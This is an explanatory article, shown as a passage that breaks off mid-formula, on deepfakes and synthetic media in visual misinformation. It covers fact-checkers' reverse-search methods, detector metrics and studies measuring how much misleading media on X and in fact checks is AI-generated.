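# Deepfakes and synthetic media in multimodal misinformation

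## Reused, edited and generated media: the basic ideas

Multimodal misinformation is a false or misleading claim that combines words with an image, a video or a sound recording. The words may appear in a caption, a voice-over or the picture itself, and the media serves as evidence for them. Often the media is real and only its description is false. In other cases, someone has altered real media or used a generative AI model (a program that produces new images, video or sound, usually from a written request) to make media that fits the claim.

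In October 2026, Yemen's Houthi movement attacked King Khalid International Airport in Riyadh, the Saudi capital, with missiles. *Footage shows deadly Houthi missile strike on Riyadh airport* (Israel National News, 2026) reported at least 13 dead and more than 300 injured, and included footage from the broadcaster Al Arabiya. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, examined other videos that social media users had presented as footage of attacks there on 10 and 11 October. In *Old and fake videos shared as Riyadh airport attacks* (2026), it found that one clip was AI-generated and another was old footage of Dubai airport. One compilation mixed false material with a genuine video of the Riyadh attacks.

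The same mixture has appeared outside Riyadh. After US forces seized the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026, AI-generated images, old videos and altered photos all spread within hours, as CBS News reported in *Altered and misleading images proliferate on social media after Maduro's capture*.

Some pictures that accompany false claims contribute little to them. *AMMEBA* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the media in a large set of English-language fact checks, counted media as "materially relevant" only if removing them would make the claim incoherent or much less effective, leave it short of evidence, or remove the claim altogether. The Dubai clip clearly meets this definition, but a stock photo of a syringe above a false sentence about vaccines probably doesn't. Dufour and colleagues acknowledge that the judgment is partly subjective, and their raters needed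 several rounds of trial labelling to agree on it.

### Three visual forms

Out-of-context media are authentic media that someone presents with a false account of who, what, where or when. Some studies call them "miscaptioned". One of these, *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026), found that they were the most common of the three forms on the social network X. The false part is usually something that a viewer cannot see, such as which city a burning building stands in or what year it burned. *XNote* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,088 X posts that paired a real image with misleading text, and labelled which facts the text got wrong. The text misstated the event in 69% of posts, the time and the people involved in 57% each, and the place in 41%. It misdescribed visible objects and visible actions in only about 12% each.

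Edited media are real recordings that someone has partly altered, by hand or with AI. Full Fact's *Video of Flydubai plane isn’t from Israel flight attack incident* (2026) examines a clip that users shared as footage from a flight on which someone had reportedly stabbed a pilot. Its maker had combined genuine pictures of a different flight, over Dubai, with genuine sound from a 2022 video about turbulence, producing a scene that never took place. The practice is much older than computers. Dufour and colleagues reproduce a 1937 photograph of Stalin from which a retoucher later airbrushed his associate Nikolai Yezhov, who had fallen from favour.

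Synthetic media are images, video or audio that a generative AI model has produced wholly or largely. Deepfakes are synthetic or AI-altered media that imitate a real, identifiable person's face, body or voice. A generated picture of Maduro is therefore a deepfake, unlike one of a burning airport. According to Dufour and colleagues, someone coined the word "deepfake" in a Reddit post in late 2017 for face swaps made with neural networks. The later term "cheapfake" refers to deception that needs only ordinary editing software or a false caption. Britt Paris and Joan Donovan spread the term with a 2019 report for the research institute Data & Society.

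The borders between reused, edited and generated media are not sharp. The European Broadcasting Union's *AI-generated video of attack on Sanaa airport based on genuine photo* describes a clip generated from a real photograph of an Israeli strike in Yemen. Users often posted the clip beside the photograph, with credits to the news agency Reuters, which made it look more authentic. "Synthetic" seems the better label because a model produced the moving pictures, but one could argue for "edited".

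The three forms don't cover everything either. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual MultiModal Misinformation*, compared earlier classifications and found different names for the same trick, and similar names for categories that differ in scope. For example, "manufactured" in one scheme can include face swaps, but "fabricated" in another cannot. Their own scheme has 25 mechanisms. One is exaggeration, as in a post that announced a ban on the Chinese AI app DeepSeek on all Apple and Google devices, above a screenshot that mentioned only Italy and some other countries. Finer categories are harder to apply. When two of the researchers labelled the same 100 posts, they agreed on the broad mechanism in 65% of cases and on the sub-mechanism in 57%. Chrysidis and colleagues used only the three broad forms, and their largely automatic labels matched manual ones in 87% to 95%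 of a 600-post sample, depending on the form and on whether the post held an image or a video. The first study measured agreement between two people and the second between software and people, but the results suggest that the three-way division is workable.

### How fact-checkers trace a reused image

The standard way to expose an out-of-context image is to find where it appeared before. Software can partly automate this search. Done by hand, the search goes roughly as follows.

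1. The checker gives the picture to a reverse image search engine, which takes an image in place of words and returns web pages with the same or similar images. For a video, the checker searches for single frames. Soch Fact Check's *Old unrelated video falsely linked to recent attack on Saudi Arabian airport* started from one frame, two to three seconds into a clip, and arrived at a five-year-old video of an explosion at the Jebel Ali port in Dubai.
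2. Among the results, the checker looks for the earliest copy. A copy that predates the event settles the matter. Full Fact's *Video of blaze doesn’t show aftermath of drone attack on US embassy* dealt with footage that users linked to a drone attack in Riyadh on 3 March. The same footage had been on YouTube since at least 6 February.
3. The checker reads the original caption, which often identifies the real event. Users shared a video of a crowd in Caracas as a demonstration for Maduro after his capture. The German broadcaster DW found a copy from November 2025 whose caption referred to a Youth Day in the city that month.
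4. Since the first uploader can be wrong too, the checker confirms the place and the date from something else, such as maps, street-level photographs, news reports or official pictures. DW found that the Venezuelan government had published its own photos of the Youth Day. In another case Full Fact established that a supposed fire at an airport in Dubai was a fire at a market in Ajman, another city in the United Arab Emirates, in 2020.

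Disproving a caption does not require this full procedure. The YouTube copy of the Riyadh blaze had no description to identify the fire, but its date was enough to disprove the caption. Ma and colleagues give a case where even the date is uncertain. In August 2023 an X user posted a photo of a bright beam, supposedly taken before the wildfires in Hawaii. A user-written correction identified it as a SpaceX rocket launch in 2019, but a web page found through the reverse search dated the launch to 2018. Either year rules out the story about the fires.

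All of this assumes that an original exists. The second step fails for a synthetic image because the earliest copy is only the fabrication's first appearance, with no true caption to recover and no place or date to confirm. Full Fact's *Likely AI image of destroyed planes* traced a picture of wrecked airliners in Tel Aviv to a since-deleted TikTok video that was almost certainly AI-generated. Full Fact also traced a video of Tel Aviv's airport in ruins no further than an Instagram account.

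Tracing generated media to its source can still help if the maker disclosed the use of AI. A video of celebrations in Venezuela had more than 13 million views, and DW found that its creator had labelled it as AI-generated. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, quoted the maker of a widely shared picture of Maduro, who had written on X about creating it with AI.

A reverse search that finds nothing is weak evidence of fabrication, because genuine footage from an hour ago has no earlier copy either. When Ma and colleagues ran reverse searches for 1,088 published news photographs, they obtained usable pages for only 779, because some images had no duplicates online, some links were dead and some searches failed.

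The remaining checks are to compare the file with other evidence of the same event and to look for signs of generation. Full Fact did both in *AI picture of Saudi tower attack circulates online* (2026). The picture of a badly damaged skyscraper did not match official images, and a detection tool from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, flagged it as made with OpenAI's software. In *FAKE Video Shows Missile Striking Saudia Airliner At Airport In Riyadh* (2026), the American outlet Lead Stories ran a clip of a missile destroying a parked airliner through five detection tools, and none gave a strong signal. Photographs of the real wreckage were more useful, showing a terminal with a different roofline and the aircraft at a different distance from the building. In slow motion, a small service vehicle in the clip flattened like a cardboard cutout and shrank as it tumbled. Its yellow front was actually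 part of a lift that overlapped with it in the picture, so the maker may have started with an image of a real scene and used a tool to add the explosion.

### Is the file authentic, and is the claim true?

An attack on 8 October did destroy a Saudia airliner at Riyadh airport, so the fabricated clip that Lead Stories examined depicted a real event. The Dubai footage was a real recording, but what it showed had not happened in Riyadh. Whether a file is authentic is a separate question from whether the claim it accompanies is true, and all four combinations occur. In the table, "claim" means what the post asserts about the world, excluding the implied assertion that the file is a recording of it.

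| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Authentic file** | Al Arabiya's footage of the attack on Riyadh airport (Israel National News) | Old footage of Dubai airport, posted as the attack on Riyadh (Full Fact) |
| **Synthetic file** | A generated picture of Maduro in US custody, which he was | A generated video of Tel Aviv's airport in ruins, which it was not (Full Fact) |

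The Maduro picture is hard to classify because the headline was true but the visible details were invented. Full Fact confirmed the capture but rejected the image, which showed people in military fatigues leading him from a plane. PolitiFact points to a real photograph of him beside the head of the US Drug Enforcement Administration, who is not in fatigues. Whether the picture counts as true depends on how much of what it shows is treated as part of the claim. A generated lecture by the philosopher Hannah Arendt raises the same difficulty. According to Full Fact, it paraphrases her published work, so a viewer might get a fair idea of what Arendt thought while wrongly believing that she gave this lecture.

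Ma and colleagues conclude that manipulated content calls for forensic analysis of the pixels, while a false context calls for outside evidence. A detector is a model that judges from the media file alone whether the file is synthetic or altered, so it can only address authenticity. A perfect detector would flag the Maduro picture and pass the Dubai clip, although the clip is the one that misleads people about what happened.

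### How to measure a detector

Suppose that someone runs a detector on 1,000 images, of which 100 are synthetic. The counts here are invented for illustration.

| | Flagged as synthetic | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Synthetic** | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| **Authentic** | 90 (false positives) | 810 (true negatives) | 900 |

The true positive rate, often called recall, is the share of synthetic items that the detector flags, here 80/100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of authentic items that it flags, here 90/900, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are synthetic, here 80/170, or about 47%. More than half of the flagged items are therefore authentic, even though the detector flags only 10% of authentic items.

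F1 combines precision and the true positive rate into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × true positive rate / (precision + true positive rate)

This comes to about 0.59. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a detector cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. Accuracy, the share of all items classified correctly, is less informative here because the detector in the example scores 89%, while a program that never flagged anything would score 90%.

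Precision and F1 depend on the share of synthetic items in the test set. If the same detector, with the same two error rates, were tested on 500 synthetic and 500 authentic images, its precision would rise to 89% and its F1 to 0.84. With 10 synthetic images in 1,000, its precision would fall to about 7%. These scores can therefore be much higher on an evenly split test set than on a feed where most images are real.

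Most detectors output a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an image counts as synthetic. Lowering the threshold catches more synthetic images but wrongly flags more authentic ones. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes performance across all thresholds, using a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. It equals the chance that a random synthetic image scores higher than a random authentic one, with ties counting as half. If two synthetic images score 0.9 and 0.4, and three authentic ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the synthetic image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A detector with a high AUC can still classify images badly if the threshold is wrong. If every synthetic image scored 0.4 and every authentic one 0.2, the AUC would be 1, but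 a threshold of 0.5 would miss every synthetic image.

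## How synthetic media are made and attached to false claims

Most techniques for making synthetic media start from real material, such as a video, a photograph or a few seconds of someone's voice. They differ in how much of that material remains in the result, which affects what a fact-checker can find.

| Technique | What goes in | What comes out | What stays authentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face swapping | A video of one person and pictures of another | The same video with the second person's face | Body, clothes, movements and setting, often the sound |
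| Lip-syncing | A video of someone speaking and a new soundtrack | The same person mouthing new words | The picture outside the mouth area |
| Voice cloning | A sample of a voice, plus a text or another person's speech | New speech in that voice | Nothing except the resemblance |
| Text-to-image and text-to-video | A written request, sometimes with a picture | A new picture or clip | Nothing, or parts of the supplied picture |
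| Editing a region | A photograph or video, plus a marked area or an instruction | The same scene with something added, removed or changed | Most of the scene |

### Fabricated speech

A face-swapping program learns to separate a person's identity from everything else about a face, such as its angle, expression and lighting. It can then draw one person's face with another person's expression and blend it into each frame of a video. Full Fact documented a still image in which someone had put the face of Andrei Belousov, Russia's defence minister, on the actor Jason Isaacs in a scene from the film *The Death of Stalin*.

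Lip-syncing redraws the area around the mouth to fit a new soundtrack, which can come from an impressionist or a voice-cloning model, and keeps the rest of the face. In a fake video that circulated in 2022, Vladimir Putin seemed to speak of peace agreements with Ukraine. According to DW's *The deepfakes in the disinformation war*, its maker had apparently taken a real address from the Kremlin and altered the sound and the mouth movements.

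Some makers replace only the sound of a real video. *Deepfake from Turkey*, by Ukraine's state news agency Ukrinform, describes a video in which the Ukrainian commander Oleksandr Syrskyi and the official Andriy Yermak seemed to discuss bribing an American senator. According to Ukrinform, part of the footage came from real reports that Syrskyi had delivered a year earlier. A fact-checker who finds the original recording can hear what the speaker really said, but a cloned voice in an audio message has no original to find.

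In August 2026, pro-Kremlin channels on the messaging app Telegram circulated deepfakes of two Ukrainian lawmakers who appeared to call for surrender and peace talks. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, found that the clips had gathered about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026). The claim is that the two lawmakers said these words, so checking whether the clips are authentic is nearly the same as checking whether the claim is true. It's unclear how many viewers believed the clips.

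By December 2025, NewsGuard had debunked 400 false Russian claims about the war in Ukraine. Maitland and Lee (2025) analysed the claims for NewsGuard and found that influence operations had overtaken Russia's official state media as the largest source of such claims that year. The most prolific operation, which Microsoft calls Storm-1516, uses deepfake videos, AI-enabled websites and fake accounts on X.

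Other clips use invented speakers, so there is no real person to deny having made the statements. In May 2026, AI-generated "soldiers" and "rabbis" addressed Ukrainians on social media. One video, about soldiers dying so that politicians could buy villas, reached 900,000 views, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is building fake Ukrainians*. For *Weinende Soldaten, angebliche Desertion* (2026) ("Crying soldiers, alleged desertion"), published by the German-Austrian Digital Media Observatory (GADMO), the news agency AFP examined more than 70 accounts that shared AI videos of soldiers. The supposed soldiers often spoke Russian, and the clips had subtitles in languages including Greek and Polish.

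### Invented scenes

Text-to-image models learn from very large numbers of captioned pictures. Many start from random noise and remove it in small steps, steering the picture towards the written request. Video models can do this for a whole sequence of frames together, which helps people and objects keep their shape as they move. Many video models now also produce matching sound.

If the user also supplies a picture, the result depends on how heavily the picture is weighted. *Humor, Art, or Misinformation?* (Skoularikis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2025) used Stable Diffusion XL to make synthetic versions of more than 87,000 real images from X and Reddit in three ways. With a weight of 0.9 on the image and 0.1 on its caption, the output stayed close to the original, with softer textures and slightly different facial features. When the model received only a computer-written description, the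 output kept the general idea, such as a clown with red hair, but the other details were new. Equal weights on the image and description produced output between these two extremes.

AI tools can also generate a video that starts from a supplied picture. On 28 February, a Facebook page posted a six-second clip as an American attack on Iran, and it got more than 200,000 views. A reverse image search on the clip's first frame led to a still photograph in international news reports, according to MySansar's *Viral 6-Second Clip Claiming “U.S. Attack on Iran” Is AI-Generated*.

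By 2026, generating a video clip took little money or skill. Wan3.0, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in August, makes clips of up to 30 seconds from text, images, or PDF and PowerPoint files. A 30-second high-definition clip costs $6, according to gen-ai.news.

A synthetic video may show an event that never happened. In a *Fact Check* from December 2026, Lead Stories identified as AI-generated a video about an American couple who had supposedly moved to London to escape President Trump. In the video, they cannot get home during a Muslim prayer, thieves rob them, and police arrest the wife for posting a suspect's photo. Full Fact's *Video of England flags hanging from flats* (2026) examined a clip of flats where residents had supposedly hung out England flags after someone told a neighbour to remove his. Some of the flags had incorrectly drawn St George's crosses, and the sound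 had glitches. Small local stories like these are hard to disprove with outside evidence. The press might well have ignored the flags even if they had been real, so the absence of news reports proves little.

Other invented scenes are presented as footage of real events. People protested against immigration in Gosport, on the south coast of England, on 25 October 2026. Two weeks later, a Facebook account called UK Today posted a video of a crowd there chanting "Deport". Lead Stories, in *FAKE Video Of Gosport Anti-Immigration Protest Is AI-Generated* (2026), found that the soundtrack had more clapping than the video showed. One shop sign read "Tesco" and another "Teso", and a phone appeared in a protester's hand and then vanished. Two detection tools also identified the clip as AI-generated, and an image search found no matching report from an established news outlet.

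The caption of the Gosport post ended with a notice that AI had created the reel and that it did not show a verified protest. But the notice came after a headline in capitals, two sentences about the demonstration and a question to readers. Anyone who stopped reading before the notice and searched for news of a protest in Gosport would have found some, and might have concluded that the video was genuine, even though the crowd's appearance and chants were invented.

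Synthetic video can also misrepresent how a real event ended. In 2026 CNN reported that an American F-35 fighter had made an emergency landing after being hit by what was believed to be Iranian fire. *AI-Generated Video Falsely Shared as One of Iran Downing American F-35 Jet*, from the Indian news site The Quint, examined a video that showed the jet crashing. The site compared the aircraft in the video with the manufacturer's photographs and found that it was a different model.

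### Altered parts of real recordings

An editing model fills in part of a picture to match the light and texture around it. Some models redraw the whole picture, so the part the user meant to leave alone may also change slightly.

*Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026), by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, describes at least 35 videos that ISW observed between June and August 2026. Russian sources had apparently used AI to insert soldiers with flags into footage of Ukrainian settlements, to claim territory that Russian forces had not seized. Detection software rated at least ten of the videos as altered with high confidence. The other cases rest more on the judgment of observers, who noticed soldiers of improbable size and a flag that melted into a roof.

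Investigators normally test such footage by geolocation, matching its buildings and roads against maps and satellite pictures. Geolocation often fails to expose these fakes because the footage does show the settlement in question. Several of the bloggers who posted the videos attached maps. ISW advises checkers to examine the soldiers and flags instead, though the makers cut, pan and zoom so that these appear only briefly. The detection software attributed altered footage to two publicly available models, OpenAI's Sora and ByteDance's Seedance.

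These clips may be meant partly for the army's own leadership. ISW suggests that some units use them to pretend they have met deadlines. A Russian source claimed that a general had dismissed the commanders of a regiment and one of its battalions after the unit published altered footage.

A forger can also change one person in a genuine broadcast. In a clip of a speech by President Zelensky, the forger used a real television recording and completely altered the sign language interpreter's movements, according to Ukraine's government-run Center for Countering Disinformation (UNN, *Russians faked a video of a sign language interpreter during Zelenskyy's speech*).

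When AI software sharpens a blurry photograph, it has to add detail that the original doesn't contain. On 27 September 2026, a blurry picture of police arresting suspects near RAF Fairford, an air base in England, spread online and appeared in several media reports. A much sharper version, probably made from the blurry one, appeared on X the same day. Lead Stories reported in *AI Enhanced Picture of Fairford Suspects NOT An Original Photograph* (2026) that OpenAI's detection tool found the sharper version had been edited or created with the company's software. Invented detail in suspects' faces could lead people to accuse the wrong men.

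### Imitated news reports

False claims can also be presented as journalism. A video in the style of the *Financial Times* claimed that Bellingcat investigators had discovered the European Union was secretly spending frozen Russian assets. Detector Media's *Fake* identified the video as a fabrication that pro-Russian Telegram channels had circulated. A fake, AI-generated news report spread misinformation before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, according to Copeland's *Verifying drone strikes in Ukraine and major Sudanese airport reopening*, part of the BBC's live verification coverage. NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* reported that Russia's use of this tactic against the West grew 850 percent in a year.

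Some of these imitations need no AI, since a logo and a familiar layout are easy to copy, but AI makes it easier to fill them with pictures. StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking organisation, examined a cloned website whose images and video three detection tools rated as very likely AI-generated. The site exploited a real incident from three months earlier, when a Romanian fighter jet shot down a drone, probably Ukrainian, over Estonia. The debris fell in a marsh and hurt nobody. Current image models can also write legible text, so they can be used to forge letters and official documents.

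### Old synthetic clips with new captions

A synthetic clip usually stays online after its first use, and anyone can repost it with a new caption. In October 2026, people shared a video of a large mushroom cloud with claims about Ukrainian military losses. Full Fact's *AI mushroom cloud video shared with false claims it shows Ukraine* (2026) found that the video was AI-generated and had been circulating since 2025. Reposting it with a claim about Ukraine is the same technique as posting old, real footage of Dubai as Riyadh.

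Other clips of explosions have been reused in similar ways. DW's *Fact check* (2025) describes one that spread in June 2025 as footage of an Iranian missile strike on Israel. After American bombers attacked Iran's nuclear sites later that month, people shared the same clip as footage of an American strike on Iran, and it reached millions of users. Such clips may keep coming back because smoke above an unidentified city could pass for a scene from almost any war.

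*Viral videos falsely claim Israeli nuclear facility attacked* (2026), by Annie Lab, a fact-checking project at the University of Hong Kong, describes how old videos were reused to support a false claim. On 2 March 2026 a user of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, posted two clips of explosions, claiming they showed the destruction of a nuclear power plant in Israel. Fact-checkers had already debunked both clips in 2025. The Taiwanese organisation MyGoPen had traced one to a YouTube creator who labelled it as AI-generated, and the Palestinian outlet Kashif had traced the other to a TikTok account whose profile said all its videos were AI. A third video shared with the same claim was real footage of a 2017 fire at a Ukrainian ammunition depot.

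The reverse searches and date checks that expose reused photographs also work on video clips, whether or not the clips are synthetic. Duke (2025), in a *Fact Check* for Lead Stories, could not establish whether a video of lightning during a nuclear explosion was real or AI-generated. But the video had been online at least two days before the American attack it supposedly showed, so it could not have been footage of that attack.

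The original caption can also help, although it leads to the clip's maker rather than to a real event. The Quint's *AI Video of a Massive Blast* found that a clip shared as an Iranian nuclear test had been on YouTube since 16 May 2025 under a title ending in "AI video". Sometimes fact-checkers recognise footage they have already debunked. In *Footage showing tsunami engulfing Russian towns is AI-generated* (2025), Full Fact examined a compilation of ten clips and recognised four from a video it had debunked a month earlier, when it was shared as footage of flooding in Texas.

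A synthetic scene has no true place or date to confirm, so checkers compare it with the place named in the new caption. DW noted that the buildings in the clip it checked looked Soviet and that none of the bombed Iranian sites lies near a large city. Annie Lab pointed out that Israel has no operational nuclear power plant. It also checked a record of Israel's official alerts and found none for the areas of the country's two nuclear research centres between 28 February and 5 March.

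Evidence of a clip's origin can also disappear. Both clips that Annie Lab examined, along with their labels, are no longer on their makers' accounts. Anyone checking the clips today has to rely on archived copies and the fact checks from 2025.

Someone who wanted to defeat the date check could generate a new explosion video for every event. Many people repost old ones instead, which suggests that they mostly want attention for little effort. *AI’s latest problem is deepfake disaster content for farming engagement* (Vargas, 2026) describes AI-generated and recycled videos of disasters in Venezuela and China as engagement bait. Fake videos can also keep circulating after they are debunked. According to Full Fact, a fake video of a crying Ukrainian soldier was back on Facebook in September 2026, this time in a compilation.

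### Jokes and art that lose their labels

People who make synthetic clips often say that they aren't real, but a label in a caption or profile is lost when someone saves the file and uploads it elsewhere. One creator wrote on Instagram that they had made an explosion with AI and that it wasn't real. Other users then posted it as an Iranian attack on Israel, as documented in The Quint's *No, This Video Doesn't Show Iran's Attack on Israel*. DW traced a video of an American B-2 bomber being shot down over Iran to a YouTube upload that carried a notice about altered or synthetic content. The missile's zigzag path matched the one in another video, which its maker had described as gaming footage, "just for fun".

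The sharpened Fairford picture also appeared in a joke post on X, which said the police were so unsure of the suspects' nationality that they had asked the politician Jacob Rees-Mogg to verify it. The post ended with the words "Definitely satire," but someone who sees only the picture cannot tell that it accompanied a joke.

Skoularikis and colleagues tested whether software can infer the purpose of an AI-generated image from the image and the text posted with it. Their test set contains 9,576 such pairs from X and Reddit, split equally among humour or satire, art, and misinformation. All the misinformation came from X, where users had marked it as misleading in corrections called Community Notes. The best classifier, trained on synthetic versions of real images, was 71.6% accurate, compared with 33% for guessing. It had scored 96.6% on synthetic images like those in its training set.

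Accuracy was 65% with the text alone and about 63% with the image alone. The words matter in cases like a picture of an "ancient stone" in Antarctica, which could be art or a joke on its own but was posted with text that hinted at a cover-up.

The classifier recognised 86% of the misinformation from X but only 14% of the satire there. Skoularikis and colleagues attribute the low figure for satire to the scarcity of satirical X posts in the training data. Almost nine in ten of the X posts in that data were misinformation, so the classifier may partly have learned to treat the style of an X post as a sign of misinformation. Moderators using it would have to review many satirical posts wrongly flagged as misinformation.

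The idea of intent is also a problem, because a note's writer judges a post without knowing what the maker of the image was thinking. The same mushroom cloud imagery was entertainment on one account and false evidence on another. It seems more accurate to assign a purpose to the post than to the image.

### Reused and generated media compared

| | Reused real media | Newly generated media | Reused synthetic media |
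|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost** | Almost nothing | A few dollars or less for a short clip | Almost nothing |
| **Fit to the claim** | Limited to what someone once recorded | Close, apart from wrong details | Limited to existing clips, often generic ones |
| **Speed** | Minutes, once a user finds something suitable | The same day | Minutes, once a user finds something suitable |
| **Traceability** | Often to an original with a real place and date | No original, at best a label or watermark | Often to an earlier copy or fact check, never to a real event |

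Both AI-generated videos and old videos presented as new can spread false claims quickly and at little cost. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) examined an AI-generated video of damage to the Kerch Strait Bridge, which links Russia to occupied Crimea. It appeared on 17 November, the day of the supposed Ukrainian attack, so the video was online within hours. Old videos of Caracas and Dubai also spread within hours of the events they supposedly showed, and they cost nothing to make.

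The larger difference between generated and reused footage is how closely each can match a false claim. Someone passed off a real volcanic eruption in Indonesia as the American bombing of Iran in June 2025, but the tropical forest in the foreground gave it away, as DW noted. A generator could have produced a desert instead, or a particular slogan, uniform or shop sign that a user would be unlikely to find in old footage. Users don't always make the effort to match such details, as the Soviet-looking buildings in a supposed scene of Iran show.

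Synthetic media are easier to trace when they contain more real material. A fact-checker can find the photograph used to make a short clip, or the original recording of a speech whose audio was replaced, and compare the two versions to see what changed. This isn't possible when the whole scene is newly generated, because there is no original to find.

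## How much visual misinformation is synthetic, and how it spreads

Fact-checkers seldom dealt with AI-generated media until 2023. Dufour and colleagues had 83 trained raters review 135,838 English-language fact checks from 166 websites. Most of the articles date from after 2016, when fact-checkers began adding machine-readable tags called ClaimReview to their work. The raters recorded what each article reported about the media rather than their own opinions.

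About 80% of the recent claims depended on media. Images dominated until 2022, when video became more common. Among the images, the most common deception in every period was what Dufour and colleagues call context manipulation, which is roughly the same as out-of-context media. AI-generated images were a tiny share of the altered and fabricated ones until early 2023. They then rose quickly and were nearly as common as ordinary photo edits by November 2023, when the data end, although context manipulation still made up the majority.

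Part of that rise came from the fact-checkers themselves. Dufour and colleagues counted how many fact checks each image attracted, a measure they call the "Hype Index". For AI images, it rose sharply in early 2023, around the time a generated picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket went viral, and soon fell back to the level of ordinary edits. The shares count each image only once, so repeated checks of the Pope picture didn't inflate them. But the same excitement probably also affected which images fact-checkers chose to check.

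The share of claims that relied on images kept falling during the AI surge because video was growing faster. AI images may therefore have replaced other images more than they added to the total, although shares alone aren't enough to show this.

### Counting notes on X

The most detailed newer count comes from Community Notes, the user-written corrections that X shows under a post once raters who usually disagree find them helpful. In an April 2026 study, Chrysidis and colleagues started with 1.8 million notes that users wrote between January 2021 and January 2026 on posts they considered misleading. They kept the notes containing words such as "photo" or "footage" and retrieved the posts that were still online. The resulting dataset, CONVEX, contains 66,135 note-post pairs in which the post has an image and 86,131 in which it has a video.

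Two methods each produced a provisional label for every pair. One searched the note for phrases such as "reused photo", "photoshopped" or "AI-generated". The other gave the post, its media and the note to Gemma 3, a vision-language model (a general-purpose AI model that takes images and text and responds in text). If the two labels differed, Gemma 3 labeled the pair again with the keyword label as a hint, and the final label was the majority of the three. Keywords alone would not have been enough, because about 40% of the notes on AI-generated images don't explicitly identify them as AI-generated.

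The table shows each category's share and the results of the manual check of its labels. The check covered 600 pairs, 100 for each combination of label and medium.

| | Miscaptioned | Edited | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of image pairs** | 60.2% | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| **Image labels that matched the manual ones** | 92% | 95% | 91% |
| **Share of video pairs** | 75.6% | 9.3% | 12.8% |
| **Video labels that matched the manual ones** | 91% | 88% | 87% |

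Despite the labelling errors, the AI-generated share of 16.3% is roughly right for this collection. If 9% of the "AI-generated" image labels are wrong, the share falls to about 15%. But some of the images wrongly labelled as miscaptioned or edited may be AI-generated, and if all of them were, the share would be about 21%.

The notes are a bigger worry because CONVEX includes ones that X never displayed, and for most of the posts, raters never agreed on any note. If a user wrongly called a real photograph AI-generated, the software would probably have labeled it that way too. The manual check can't fully rule this out, since it used the same pairs of post and note. A smaller issue is that the shares are based on notes rather than posts, and posts with AI media get slightly fewer notes each. Counting posts would probably raise the AI shares by a percentage point or two.

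The AI share also changed a lot over the period. CONVEX has 1,524 AI-generated images for 2023, 3,822 for 2024 and 5,520 for 2025. Edited media was fairly stable, and miscaptioned media remained the largest category throughout. Growth in AI-generated content accelerated towards the end, most of all in video.

Chrysidis and colleagues found that the surges often coincided with releases of new models. AI image notes rose when OpenAI publicly released DALL-E 3, which they date to August 2024, and again in April 2025, when OpenAI gave free users the image generator in GPT-4o. A later rise coincided with the release of Google's Nano Banana Pro. Video notes jumped after the releases of OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3.1.

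Cheaper and better tools plausibly produce more fakes, but the evidence is only that peaks in fakes coincide with model releases. Models are now released so often that almost any peak will have a release nearby. Wars and elections also cause surges. For example, the fake explosions of June 2025 followed the fighting between Israel and Iran.

### The same platform with a different filter

Borenstein and colleagues also used Community Notes but got rather different results. They collected 26,979 posts with images, in seven languages, from the same five years, and a vision-language model sorted the posts into the researchers' 25 mechanisms. The most common broad category, with more than 7,000 posts, was "slanted" images, which give a biased or exaggerated impression of the truth. Images that merely decorate a false claim came second, and images with a mismatched context came third. AI-generated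 images were about as common as forged ones, such as fake documents.

Miscaptioned images make up 60% of one collection but are only the third-largest group in the other. I think most of the gap comes from how the researchers chose posts. Chrysidis and colleagues required the note to mention a picture or video, which users do mainly when something is wrong with the picture or video itself. Borenstein and colleagues took posts that contained an image, whatever the note discussed. That brought in material such as maps that supposedly predict earthquakes, which are especially common in Japanese. They also discarded notes that raters had found unhelpful.

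Two researchers checked a sample of the model's labels and judged 79% of them correct. Only seven images in the sample were labelled AI-generated, and six of those labels were correct, so it's hard to know how well the model recognises this category.

AI-generated images were over-represented in posts about technology and science. Borenstein and colleagues also ran their model on 3,629 items from the earlier fact-check survey, where mismatched context dominated and AI images were rarer than on X. They attribute the lower AI figure to the age of the data, which end in October 2023. Age probably explains most of the difference, but professional fact-checkers also choose different posts than X users do.

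### What goes viral

A category can be small and still reach many people. To measure this, Chrysidis and colleagues added up each post's likes, reposts and replies, and called a post viral if its total was in the top 1% for that month and medium. They then calculated a "virality share" for each category:

V = P(category | viral) / P(category)

The fraction is the category's share of viral posts divided by its share of all posts in the collection. A value of 1 means that posts in the category go viral at the same rate as posts in the collection overall.

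| | Miscaptioned | Edited | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Images** | 0.91 | 1.02 | 1.56 |
| **Video** | 0.97 | 1.13 | 1.25 |

AI-generated images make up 16.3% of the image collection and, with V = 1.56, about 16.3% × 1.56 = 25% of viral image posts. For AI video, the same calculation gives 12.8% × 1.25 = 16%. These results are approximate because the published values of V are averages of monthly ratios. By the same calculation, miscaptioned media still account for over half of viral images and nearly three-quarters of viral videos.

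The monthly figures are based on few posts. The image collection averages around 2,000 entries a month, so the top 1% is about 20, and a single popular AI picture changes the AI share of that group by five percentage points. Chrysidis and colleagues acknowledge this volatility, but they still found AI content over-represented in most months, with peaks in mid-2024 and mid-2025. A few unusually popular pictures therefore don't explain the result.

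The kind of attention also differs. Chrysidis and colleagues treat likes as passive engagement, and reposts and replies as active. For each post they took the logarithm of the three counts, so that a handful of enormous posts would not dominate, and measured how many standard deviations each count lay above or below that month's average. The engagement index is:

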